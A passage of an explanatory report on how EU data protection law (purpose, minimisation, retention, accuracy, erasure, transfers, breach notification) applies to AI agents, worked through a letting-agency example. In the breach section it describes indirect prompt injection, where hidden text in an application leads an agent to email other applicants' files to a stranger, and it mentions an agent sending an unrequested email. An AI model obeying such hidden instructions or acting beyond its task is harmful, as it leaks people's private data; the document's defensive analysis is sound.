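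The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants, whose users invent new tasks every day. The ICO accepts that fully specifying what a user wants becomes harder as agents gain autonomy. One solution is to set the purpose for each task instead of for the whole product. An employee who asks the assistant to chase three overdue references has stated a specific purpose before the agent opens any messages. This works for new data that the agent collects. For emails already in the mailbox, the agency fixed its purposes when it collected them, so each new task must either serve one of those purposes or pass the compatibility test. If the model proposes a step that does neither, the agent should stop and ask a person. Automated checks can help catch such steps.

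### Minimisation depends on the query

A specific purpose does not by itself limit the amount of data used. Meta had a clear aim, to show users advertisements likely to interest them, but it used a vast range of information to pursue it. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to this in the Austrian courts. He had received advertisements aimed at gay people, although SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* reports that he had published nothing about his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. He later mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion.

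In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice held that data minimisation prevents a company from combining and analysing all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without limiting the time period or distinguishing between types of data. This applies whether the data come from the user or from others, and whether they were collected on the company's platform or elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, the Court considered it particularly intrusive to collect data about a user's activity both on and off the social network. The Court also held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a panel discussion did not entitle Meta to process other data about it, such as data from partner websites and apps, for personalised advertising.

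An agent that combines the mailbox, the tenant database, a credit score and some web pages does something similar on a small scale. The ruling concerns advertising by a company that tracks people continuously, whereas the letting agency makes one decision about one flat. But data minimisation binds every controller, and losing a flat matters more to most people than seeing an unwelcome advertisement. The agency would find it hard to defend a query with no limit on the period or type of data. Under the second part of the ruling, if an applicant has spoken about his depression on a podcast, the agent may not treat this as permission to gather other information about his health.

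The AEPD illustrates minimisation with an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The organisation could download the list, which would mean processing every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. It might even use a "zero-knowledge" method, which confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it. The AEPD points out that these options are the same whether a person or an agent does the checking. The important factors are how the organisation designed the task and what instructions it gave.

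The AEPD also applies minimisation to each operation separately. An agent does not need the recipient's name to check the grammar of an email. It needs the name when it sends the email, but it has no reason to analyse the text again. This is stricter than asking whether the agent needs the data at some point during the task, and it changes the result for the mailbox search.

That search for the flat's address returned 140 messages, of which 71 were necessary for the shortlist as a whole. If the agent has already assessed the applications and only has to read the references, it needs nine messages, the letters from five employers and former landlords.

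| Query | Messages returned | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox, for the flat's address | 140 | 9 |
| The applications folder, since the advertisement appeared | 71 | 9 |
| The same folder and period, only from referees whom applicants named | 9 | 9 |

With the first query, about 94% of what the agent reads is irrelevant to the step. The mailbox and the agent's permissions are the same in all three rows, so restrictions on access to the mailbox tool cannot explain the difference between them. The agency has to restrict the queries as well, for example by having its software reject any search that does not specify a folder, a start date and a list of senders.

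It can apply the guest-list approach to the answers too. To check whether an applicant earns at least three times the rent, the agent could call a separate program that reads the payslip and returns only "yes" or "no". Neither the model nor the US company that runs it would receive the payslip. The program would still process it, so the benefit is that fewer parties see it.

Emails are harder to filter than database records because they have no fixed fields. The AEPD suggests labelling such material in advance, extracting only what the task needs, and filtering data as they move between steps, possibly with a small language model. Labelling means processing the whole mailbox once, so it makes more sense for an agency that will run hundreds of searches than for one with a single flat to let.

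Narrow queries can also miss relevant data. If a former landlord replies from his private address, the third query won't find his letter, and the applicant may appear to have no reference. Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so a search that leaves out what the decision depends on is a poor way to comply. The agent could start with the narrow query and widen it by one step if a reference is missing, or ask the applicant.

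Some people the ICO consulted preferred this gradual approach, in which an agent gets more access once it has proved reliable. Others argued that broad access from the start lets an agent learn and personalise its results. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. That seems right under the EU's rules too. Better results can justify using more data only if the purpose requires those results, and choosing a tenant does not require data about everyone who has ever written to the agency.

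### Information from the open web

An agent with a browser can also collect information about applicants from public websites. The closest official text is the EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping, but it concerns private companies that gather web pages to train generative AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EDPB expects these companies to consider using artificial data instead, to set precise collection criteria, and to exclude categories of website that are sensitive by nature. They should also respect robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. During and after collection, they should filter out identifiers such as social security numbers, and either anonymise the data or replace names with codes. The consultation ran until the end of October 2026, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

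The EDPB considers untargeted crawling, which follows links wherever they lead, riskier than scraping limited to certain domains or topics, because the company may not know what personal data it is collecting. An agent's web search usually has a narrow target, which reduces that risk, but a search that targets a person can affect her more than untargeted crawling would. If a letting agency's agent searches for an applicant's name, it brings together everything it finds about her and uses it to decide whether she gets a flat, whereas one mention of her among millions of pages in a training dataset might have no effect on her. The agency should therefore first ask whether it needs the search at all, since references and proof of income will usually be enough.

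The draft's approach to people's expectations is easier to apply to agents. If a website uses robots.txt, a login page or a CAPTCHA to keep out automated visitors, and prohibits the use of its data for AI training, the EDPB concludes that its users do not expect scraping. Someone who shows her profile only to other members of a social network would be just as surprised if a letting agency's AI agent used an employee's password to read it.

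The EDPB also accepts that collecting special category data for training is not automatically unlawful if it is purely incidental and hard to anticipate, and if the company has safeguards at every stage. This gives some support to a deployer whose agent comes across a diagnosis in an email, but much less to one whose agent searches the web for a named person, because such a search is likely to reveal information about health, religion or politics.

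### Training models on private messages

The emails and chats an agent reads are valuable to providers for training the next model, a purpose that has little to do with the user's task. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's DPC revealed that some of the technology companies it supervises had planned to use them in this way.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the regulator had spent recent weeks talking with these companies about agents, other "personalised intelligence tools" and model training. Several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private message services through a user's interactions with an agent or similar tool. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, they gave clear commitments not to train on private communications.

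The DPC is concerned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages opens up some of the most private information about a person on an unprecedented scale, and also exposes people who write to the user and are unlikely to know about the agent. It calls training on private communications a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and states that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The DPC will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments, and will take further action if necessary.

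The outcome on special category data is less complete. The DPC sees significant risks, for example, in connecting agents to services that hold health data. It told the companies that they may not use special category data for training unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have committed not to use such data. Discussions on this and other issues are continuing.

The DPC does not explain which GDPR articles a provider would breach by training on private messages, but the compatibility test supports its conclusion. A friend writes to the user in confidence, the provider receives the message only to help with a task, and training a commercial model has no close link to that task. The message may be very personal, and removing it from a trained model is close to impossible. Public posts have a different context, which may be why Meta could begin training on them in 2025 after discussions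 with the DPC.

The DPC also reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training, which helps account holders who read the settings. It does little for the friend, who doesn't use the service and so has no reason to look for an opt-out. A commitment not to train on messages at all protects her far better.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) statement reports commitments by companies and is not a formal decision or a judgment. No court has tested the DPC's view that such training is unlawful. The DPC does not name the companies or publish the wording of their commitments, so outsiders cannot tell whether these cover material derived from messages, such as an agent's summaries. Companies that made no commitment can still expect the DPC to apply the same reading of the law to them if it supervises them. Customers of any other provider have to check their contracts. The statement is also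 confined to the training of models. The DPC does not rule on whether an agent may read a friend's message to draft the user's reply, and says only that it will continue to assess other data protection issues that agents raise.

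## Storing personal data in memory and logs

A provider that promises not to train models on private messages may still keep copies of them, and so may the deployer. Every copy needs a purpose and a lawful basis for as long as it exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats "remembered" information as a separate state with its own questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention. For example, the letting agency's AI agent has good reason to read an applicant's salary in May, but by September a note of that salary may be wrong, and it serves no purpose once the flat has a tenant.

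### Four places where an agent leaves data

| Place | What it contains | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The goal, the plan, and the emails and tool results of the current task | The agent's software, after each tool call | Until the task ends, unless the software saves the session | Data minimisation |
| Long-term memory | Notes, summaries and search indexes | The model proposes a note and the software saves it | Indefinitely, unless somebody sets an expiry date | Storage limitation and accuracy |
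| Activity logs | Times, tools and inputs, often with the full text of results | The agent's software and each service it uses, automatically | As long as the settings say | Accountability and security, within storage limitation |
| Copies held by model and tool providers | Prompts, queries and files | The providers' systems | As long as the contract or the provider's policy says | A processor must delete or return the data when its service ends. A separate controller is responsible for its own copy. |

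Working memory can unintentionally become long-term memory. When a task becomes too long for the model's input, many agents have the model summarise the earlier steps, and some save the summary for the next session. An email the agent needed only once may then remain as a sentence in that summary.

The AEPD divides long-term memory into facts, past events and rules for performing tasks. In the letting agency's case, "applicant 31 works nights" is a fact, "applicant 31's employer took nine days to confirm her salary" is an event, and "ask for payslips before references" is a rule. The rule contains no personal data, and it is probably the most useful for the next letting. The regulator gives the example of a customer service agent that stores old cases to give better answers. The controller of such an agent has to ask whether the memory needs past customers' data at all, and whether the agent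 may lawfully use that data when serving someone else.

A controller can keep everything in one store and let the agent pick what it needs, or divide the memory by activity, case and user. With a separate compartment for each flat, the letting agency can delete the data from a finished letting in one step. A single store is harder to delete data from, and the AEPD warns that customers could use manipulative prompts to extract information about other people from it.

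### Setting a retention period

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) ties the retention period to the controller's purposes, but the GDPR sets no fixed periods. Under Recital 39, controllers should set time limits for deletion or for regular review.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the second SCHUFA judgment (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the Court of Justice examined how long a private credit agency had stored insolvency data. German courts had released two insolvent people early from their remaining debts, and the public insolvency register showed this for six months. SCHUFA, the agency, copied such entries into its own database and kept them for three years, as its industry's code of conduct provided. It refused to delete the two people's entries, and the regulator in the state of Hesse considered the storage lawful.

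The Court held that SCHUFA could not rely on legitimate interests to keep the entries after the register had deleted them. The release from debt was meant to let people return to economic life, and SCHUFA's customers counted the entry against them. The German legislature had decided that the individual's interests outweigh the public's after six months. A regulator had approved the code of conduct, but a code cannot change the conditions in Article 6.

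The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a second copy of the entries during the six months. SCHUFA had stored them in case a customer asked for them. The Court noted that holding the same data in several places makes the interference with privacy worse.

Agent memory raises the same problem whenever a note is kept after its source has been deleted. If the agency deletes old rent arrears from its tenant database but the agent's note about them remains, the deletion has achieved little. The agency's own deletion rule lacks the authority of a statute, so the comparison is limited, but the agency would still struggle to explain why its agent needs information that it no longer needs itself. Notes saved in case they prove useful have the same weakness as SCHUFA's stock of entries, and a software company's default setting is an even weaker justification for keeping them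 than an approved code of conduct.

A retention period should be based on the purpose of the data and the event that ends that purpose. Suppose the agency lets the flat on 1 June, and national law gives rejected applicants three months to claim discrimination. The agency can delete their payslips and bank statements on 1 June, and keep the applications and the reasons for rejection until early September. It can keep the note "Credit service slow before 9 a.m." because the note isn't about a person. *Digi* showed that forgetting to delete data is not a defence. The AEPD recommends separate retention periods for each category of data and each component, with a procedure that carries out the deletion.

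The AEPD also suggests switching off persistent memory for risky subtasks, which in this example could include reading bank statements. It distinguishes this from prompting the model to ignore stored data, which leaves the data in place.

### Logs as evidence and as a risk

Without logs, the agency could not show which emails its agent opened or find out why it wrote to the wrong person. The AEPD therefore wants records of the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the services it uses, including inputs and outputs. But a log that contains the full text of every result is a second copy of the mailbox, including the email about chemotherapy. It also records what each employee asked the agent to do. The AEPD warns of "hyper-surveillance" and says companies might use logs for other purposes, such as adjusting a language model.

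The risk is greater if several activities share a component. If the agency uses one model service for lettings, repairs and payroll, that service's log brings together data from all three.

The AEPD recommends keeping content out of the shared component's log, which should record little more than each request's origin and type. Each activity has its own log, which may contain content if the controller's policy allows it. These logs should hold only what traceability and security require, use codes instead of names, and have expiry dates.

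This prevents one log from accumulating everything, but the controller still has to decide how much content each activity's log needs. The agency could record a reference instead of the text, such as "10:14, opened message 4471 to check a reference". After the agency deletes the message, the entry still shows what the agent did. The disadvantage is that nobody can then reconstruct what the model read, which may matter if an applicant disputes her rejection. Keeping the full text for a few weeks and the references for longer seems a sensible compromise. (Whether applicants may see such entries is a question about the right of access.)

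### False notes and invented facts

Suppose a former landlord writes that applicant 31 twice asked to pay her rent a few days late, and the agent saves "missed two rent payments". When she later applies for another flat, the agent finds the note, ranks her last and saves a second note, "rejected before because of arrears". The two notes seem to confirm each other, although both stem from the same misreading.

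The accuracy principle requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. For an agent's memory, it seems reasonable to attach the source and date to each note, mark guesses as guesses, and have the agent reopen the source before it uses a note against somebody. Nobody can check a note against its source once the source, such as a landlord's email, has been deleted, so the controller should normally delete a note about a person when it deletes the source.

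Applicant 31 can demand correction under Article 16. The agency has to correct the first note and find the second note, which depends on it. It also has to inform anyone who received either note, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. She can also require the agency under Article 18 to stop using the notes while it checks them.

Opinions are harder to correct. In *Nowak*, the Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so an exam candidate cannot have his wrong answers corrected afterwards. By the same reasoning, a log entry showing that the agent wrote "missed two rent payments" is an accurate record of what the agent did, even if the statement is false. The agency should mark the entry as an error instead of rewriting it.

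Language models can also invent facts without misreading anything. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, Pesch (2025) argues that false statements about people in a model's output conflict with the accuracy principle. She adds that a model can produce such statements even about people missing from its training data, for example because a prompt mentions them.

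The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about this against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about him in a way that would also hide other information. The second was the 2025 Norwegian complaint about the murders ChatGPT invented. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by early December 2026.

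*German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements that its AI had generated in search results (26 O 869/26). The ruling supports the view that companies are responsible for what their models produce, but it does not settle what the GDPR's accuracy principle requires.

A deployer can edit a note in its agent's memory, so it has a weaker claim of technical difficulty than OpenAI. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), discusses a chatbot that gives a person false information about herself. It concludes that she can demand access, correction and, where the conditions apply, erasure from the organisation that runs the chatbot, at least for the input and the output.

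### A rejected applicant asks for erasure

People can demand erasure under Article 17(1) if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data, they withdraw the consent the controller relied on, or the processing was unlawful. They can also demand it after objecting to processing based on legitimate interests. The Court held in the second SCHUFA judgment that the controller must then prove it has overriding grounds to continue.

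Article 17(3) contains five groups of exceptions, each limited to what is necessary:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation to process the data, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, if erasure would make them impossible or seriously impair them
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The general duty to demonstrate compliance is a weak reason for keeping a full log, because a controller can usually demonstrate compliance while keeping less. A specific legal duty to keep logs is a stronger reason. For example, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

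On 20 June, applicant 31 asks the letting agency to delete everything about her. The agent's memory contains this summary: "31 earns less than 8, 17 and 40. Weaker reference than 17. Recommend 17." The agency has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

1. **Find every copy.** A search for her name would miss the summary, so the agency also searches for "31", her email address, her telephone number and descriptions such as "the night nurse". It checks the mailbox, saved sessions, notes, logs and backups, and asks its processors to do the same.
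2. **Check the exceptions.** She is no longer a candidate, so the agent no longer needs her data. But she could still claim discrimination until 1 September, and the summary records why the agency rejected her. The agency can argue that it needs one copy for its defence. It is uncertain how likely a claim must be, so the agency should keep only the reasons for the rejection, in a restricted file that the agent cannot read.
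3. **Deal with the summary.** Replacing "31" with "another applicant" is not enough, because the agency still knows who the four finalists were. It could have the model write a new summary using only the other three applications, and check the result. Since 17 already has the flat, deleting the whole comparison is simpler. The other applicants' data do not justify keeping hers in the agent's memory.
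4. **Clean the search index.** Many agents find old text through an index that turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Deleting an email does not necessarily remove its entry, which may include the passage itself. Software can sometimes reconstruct a short text even from the numbers. The agency must delete the entries or rebuild the index from what remains.
5. **Inform the recipients.** The agency tells its processors to delete their copies. Article 19 also requires it to inform others who received her data, such as the credit agency, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. As a separate controller, the credit agency decides for itself whether it must delete its own file.
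6. **Make sure the data stay deleted.** The agency repeats the search and tells her what it has kept and why. It also keeps a minimal record of the request, so that restoring a backup does not bring her data back.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

If the software company had trained a model on the agent's notes, deleting the notes would not change the model. Applicant 31's rights over the model would depend on whether its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain personal data. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this.

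Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training stores how likely tokens are to occur together, and no token refers to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number does. The regulator concluded that merely storing a model is not processing of personal data, and that people's rights cover inputs and outputs but not the model.

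The HmbBfDI also doubted that extracting training data is a realistic way to identify anyone. Researchers had carried out one such attack for about 200 dollars, but the HmbBfDI objected that this figure covered only the cost of 25 million queries, and not the expertise, the time, or the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of partial training data.

The EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Information "absorbed" in a model's parameters can still relate to a person, even if only a machine can read it. A model designed to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about any person, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The usual GDPR test applies,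 which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. The developer needs evidence of anonymity, such as records of how it filtered the data and tests against known attacks.

The EDPB has the better argument about tokens. A document on a computer also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, yet it can still contain personal data. The HmbBfDI's point about effort is stronger, but the effort required depends on the model and on current techniques, which supports examining each case. Pesch observes that a question beginning "Who is" can be enough to extract training data from a chatbot.

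The EDPB's approach creates uncertainty. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times in the EDPB's opinion, and expects regulators to diverge.

Hamburg's regulator may since have abandoned its view. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that it expressly did so at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Germany's federal regulator opened a consultation on the subject in July 2025, stating that models can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI, 2025). Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten, wrote in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026) that the legal treatment of such memorised data still needed to be clarified.

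The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 could help resolve the dispute. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft treats information as anonymous if it does not relate to a person or if the person is not identifiable. Hamburg's argument about tokens concerns the first condition, and its argument about effort concerns the second. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) adds that the draft follows the relative approach of *EDPS v SRB*. If that approach applies to model weights, a model could contain personal data for the developer that holds the training data, but not for a letting agency that can only send it questions.

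For most deployers, the dispute matters less than what they do with the model. Pesch argues that using a ready-made model for a particular task does not usually increase the risk of identifying people in its original training data. But if a company trains the model further on its own files, those files become the main concern. She considers removing data from a model laborious but not usually impossible, and warns that removal can make the remaining data easier to extract. A letting agency that wants its agent to improve should therefore store general rules as notes and keep applicants' files out of training.

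## Sending personal data to tools, other agents and other countries

When an AI agent fetches a credit score, the applicant's data are sent several times and reach at least three companies, even if the agent's log shows only one tool call. Suppose the letting agency has chosen applicant 17 for the flat and wants to confirm that she can pay the rent. The agency rents its AI agent from a software company in the EU, and the language model runs in the United States.

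1. The software company's system sends the model the goal, the steps so far, and applicant 17's email with her payslip.
2. The model returns a tool call containing her name, date of birth and address.
3. The system sends these three details to the credit agency.
4. The credit agency returns a score and may record that a landlord asked about her.
5. The system adds the score to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again.

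The US company therefore receives the payslip twice, although nobody needs a payslip to fetch a credit score.

### What each recipient requires

Under Article 4(9), a recipient is generally any person or organisation, including a processor, to which personal data is disclosed. The recipient's role determines what the letting agency needs for each disclosure.

| Recipient | Role | What it receives | What the disclosure requires |
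|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Processor | Emails, tool calls and the score | A processor contract under Article 28 |
| US model company | Processor that the software company brings in | The model's whole input, twice | The letting agency's permission, a contract with the same data protection obligations, and a ground for sending data outside the EU |
| Credit agency | Separate controller | Name, date of birth and address | A lawful basis for the letting agency's disclosure, and another for the credit agency's own use |

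The letting agency's lawful basis normally covers both processors. If the US company breaks its obligations, Article 28(4) makes the software company liable to the agency.

Real systems often have more recipients than this, such as a service that connects the agent to its tools or one that monitors tool calls for errors. The AEPD expects controllers to check each service's contract terms, international transfers and retention periods. If the processing could seriously affect people, it wants evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests and incidents that other customers have reported.

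Sending personal data to another agent discloses the data to the organisation that runs it. If the letting agency's agent asks an employer's agent to confirm a salary, the employer is a separate controller, as it would be if a clerk had phoned its payroll office. Because agents can exchange free text, the agency's agent might also reveal something the employer doesn't need to know, such as that applicant 17's bank statement looked odd. The AEPD recommends rigid formats for what an agent sends to its tools, and they make sense for messages to other agents too. The agency could allow its agent to ask only "Does this person earn at least 3,300 euros a month?", and only at an address the agency has verified.

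### Transfers outside the EU

The EDPB's Guidelines 05/2021 describe a transfer as a disclosure by a controller or processor subject to the GDPR to another controller or processor outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Steps 1 and 5 above are transfers. If the agency downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, it sends no data to China, so the model's country of origin is irrelevant. The DPC found in a 2025 decision against TikTok, which the company has challenged, that data stored outside China is still transferred there if staff in China can open it remotely.

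Chapter V of the GDPR requires one of the following for every transfer, in addition to a lawful basis:

- **An adequacy decision.** The European Commission has found that the country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, as it has for Japan, Switzerland and the UK.
- **Appropriate safeguards.** Companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, a text that the Commission has approved and that the parties may not weaken.
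- **An exception in Article 49**, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract with the data subject. Recital 111 limits the contract exception to occasional transfers, so it does not suit an agent that sends data abroad at every turn.

If none of these is available, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing another type.

In *Schrems II* (C-311/18, 2020), the Court of Justice ruled on both usual grounds for transfers to the US. Maximilian Schrems had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to its US parent, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The Court invalidated the Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for US companies that joined a certification scheme, because US surveillance law did not limit access to what was strictly necessary and Europeans could not bring their complaints before an independent tribunal. The Privacy Shield lost its effect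 immediately.

The Court upheld standard contractual clauses, but they do not bind foreign governments. The sender must check whether the destination country's law undermines the clauses, add further protection if it does, and stop the transfer if no protection would be enough.

The Commission adopted a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It covers only companies that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they follow the framework's rules, so the letting agency should check whether the company that provides the model is on the department's public list. If it isn't, the transfer needs standard contractual clauses.

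Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework. He argued that the new US Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that intelligence agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. In *Latombe* (T-553/23, September 2025), the General Court rejected both arguments. The US attorney general can dismiss the review court's judges only for specified reasons, and the General Court held that judicial review after collection was enough.

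Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (C-703/25 P), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*. He asks the Court of Justice to annul the framework itself or, failing that, to send the case back, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the framework remains valid.

The appeal could end without a ruling on US law. As EU Law Analysis (2025) explains, Latombe sued directly instead of going through a national court, so he had to prove that the framework directly affected him. The General Court left that question open and ruled on the merits, but the Court of Justice could dismiss the case on that ground.

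Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework vulnerable to changes in US politics. This concern is fair because the General Court assessed US law as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025 the US president dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the Commission had counted among the safeguards. The Commission must suspend or repeal its decision if protection in the US is no longer adequate.

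Many companies sign standard contractual clauses as a fallback. The clauses would help if the framework fell for a technical reason, but much less if the Court again found fault with US surveillance law, because the sender would then have to supply the protection that the law lacks. Encryption would not solve this, because a model cannot work on text it receives only in encrypted form. In its Recommendations 01/2020, the EDPB could not find an effective technical measure for a cloud company that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive access. A model that runs in the EU is the safer fallback for the letting agency.

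### The sign-in link in *Bindl*

*Bindl v Commission* (T-354/22, January 2025) shows that even a sign-in link can cause an unlawful transfer. In March 2022 Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, registered for an event on a website run by the European Commission. The login page had a "Sign in with Facebook" link, and when he clicked it, his browser sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. At that time the Privacy Shield had been invalidated and its successor had not yet been adopted. The Commission had no contractual clauses or other safeguards in place, and only Facebook's general terms governed the link.

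The General Court held the Commission responsible because it had created the conditions for the transfer by displaying the link, even though Bindl chose to click it. The court awarded him 400 euros for the uncertainty about what had happened to his data.

Bindl lost his other complaint about transfers, which concerned the Amazon network that delivered the website. One of his connections went to a server in Munich, and another reached the US only because he had made his computer appear to be there. The Court did not accept that the mere risk of US authorities accessing data held by Amazon's European subsidiary was a transfer. This supports deployers that use a US company's model on servers in the EU.

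The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, but its transfer rules are largely the same as the GDPR's.

*Bindl* fits most closely if the agent sends applicants a link. For example, it might find a free US booking tool and email all 60 applicants a link for choosing a viewing time. The agency would then have given them the link, as the Commission did, and nobody at the agency would have checked whether the tool's operator is certified.

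If the agent opens a link unprompted, the agency has even less of an excuse than the Commission, because its own system opened the link. The result depends on what the request contains. The IP address usually belongs to a server and may reveal nothing about a person. The web address can reveal more, for example if the agent searches a US website for an applicant's name or fills in a form with her details. Opening a personalised link in an email can also show the sender that somebody has read the message.

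The same click could have a valid ground today, because Meta has since joined the Data Privacy Framework. But an agent may reach dozens of websites whose operators have no such ground. The agency can let the agent open only approved sites, or have its software block any request that contains an applicant's details.

### When a message that went wrong is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to the data. An honest mistake is enough, such as when the agent confuses two applicants called Müller and sends one of them the other's payslip. The agency would violate the GDPR if it deliberately sold all the payslips to an insurance broker, but this would not be a personal data breach because its security would not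 have failed.

The agent's unrequested email to an applicant's employer is less clearly a breach, because the agent had permission to send emails. But the EDPB treats emails that employees send by mistake as breaches, and there is no good reason to treat software more leniently.

Prompt injection can cause much larger leaks. The AEPD distinguishes direct attacks, where someone types the harmful instruction into the agent, from indirect ones, where the agent reads it in other material. A PDF, email or web page can contain text that people cannot see but the model follows. In a "zero-click" attack, the agent only has to process an incoming message. A hidden instruction in one of the 60 applications could make the agent send the other 59 to a stranger. This would be a breach even though the agent used its normal email tool with valid permissions.

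Articles 33 and 34 set out who must hear about a breach:

- A processor must tell the controller without undue delay.
- The controller must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
- The controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It need not do so if, for example, encryption makes the data unreadable to the recipient.
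- The controller must document every breach, including those it does not report.

Under the EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Suppose the hidden instruction takes effect on Monday at 10:14. The software company discovers the leak on Tuesday and informs the letting agency at 15:00. The agency then has until Friday at 15:00 to send its first notice, which can be incomplete as long as the agency supplies the missing details later.

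The agent's log recorded the email on Monday, but an unread entry hardly makes the deployer aware of the breach. The deployer still cannot gain time to report the breach by ignoring its alerts, because under recital 87 controllers should have measures that reveal a breach immediately.

Two examples in the EDPB's Guidelines 01/2021 help to judge the risk. In the first, a course organiser sends a list of 15 participants, two of them lactose-intolerant, to the wrong people and immediately asks them to delete it. The organiser only has to keep an internal record of the breach. In the second, a public office accidentally emails jobseekers a file containing the social security numbers of more than 60,000 people, and has to notify both the regulator and the people whose data it sent.

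### The proposed change to breach notification

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed that controllers notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, within 96 hours, through a single EU portal. According to Cornelißen, the Council's October position keeps the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline but replaces the EU portal with one entry point in each country. Each entry point would also accept reports under other EU laws, such as the cybersecurity directive NIS 2.

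| Incident | Notify the regulator today? | Tell the people affected? | Notify the regulator under the Council's position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 19 receives a viewing time meant for applicant 17 and deletes it. | No | No | No |
| Applicant 19 receives applicant 17's payslip. | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| The agent's email reveals to an employer that an applicant plans to move away. | Probably | Only if the risk is high, for example because she could lose her job | Only if the risk is high |
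| A hidden instruction makes the agent send 59 applications with payslips and identity documents to a stranger. | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, within 96 hours |

The new threshold matters more than the longer deadline. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies because first reports will still be sketchy. The EDPB and the EDPS supported both changes in their joint opinion of February 2026.

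Agents can repeat a small error many times, which is a reason for some caution about the higher reporting threshold. If a fault sends one wrong payslip a week, the agency might judge each incident separately and report none of them. The Council of the EU's May draft keeps the duty to document every breach, but a regulator that receives no reports has little reason to ask for the records. Controllers should therefore assess incidents with the same cause together.

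The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would have the EDPB prepare a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to be high-risk, along with a common reporting template. The EDPB has already drafted a template under the current law. It was open for comment until 5 August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*. Until the Omnibus becomes law, the current notification threshold and 72-hour deadline apply.

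### What a breach proves about security

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. It does not require them to prevent every attack.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people, one of whom sued. The Court of Justice held that unauthorised access by outsiders does not in itself prove that security was inadequate. National courts must examine the actual measures and the risks. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and an expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient to prove this. To escape liability for damage caused by criminals, the controller must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that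 caused the damage.

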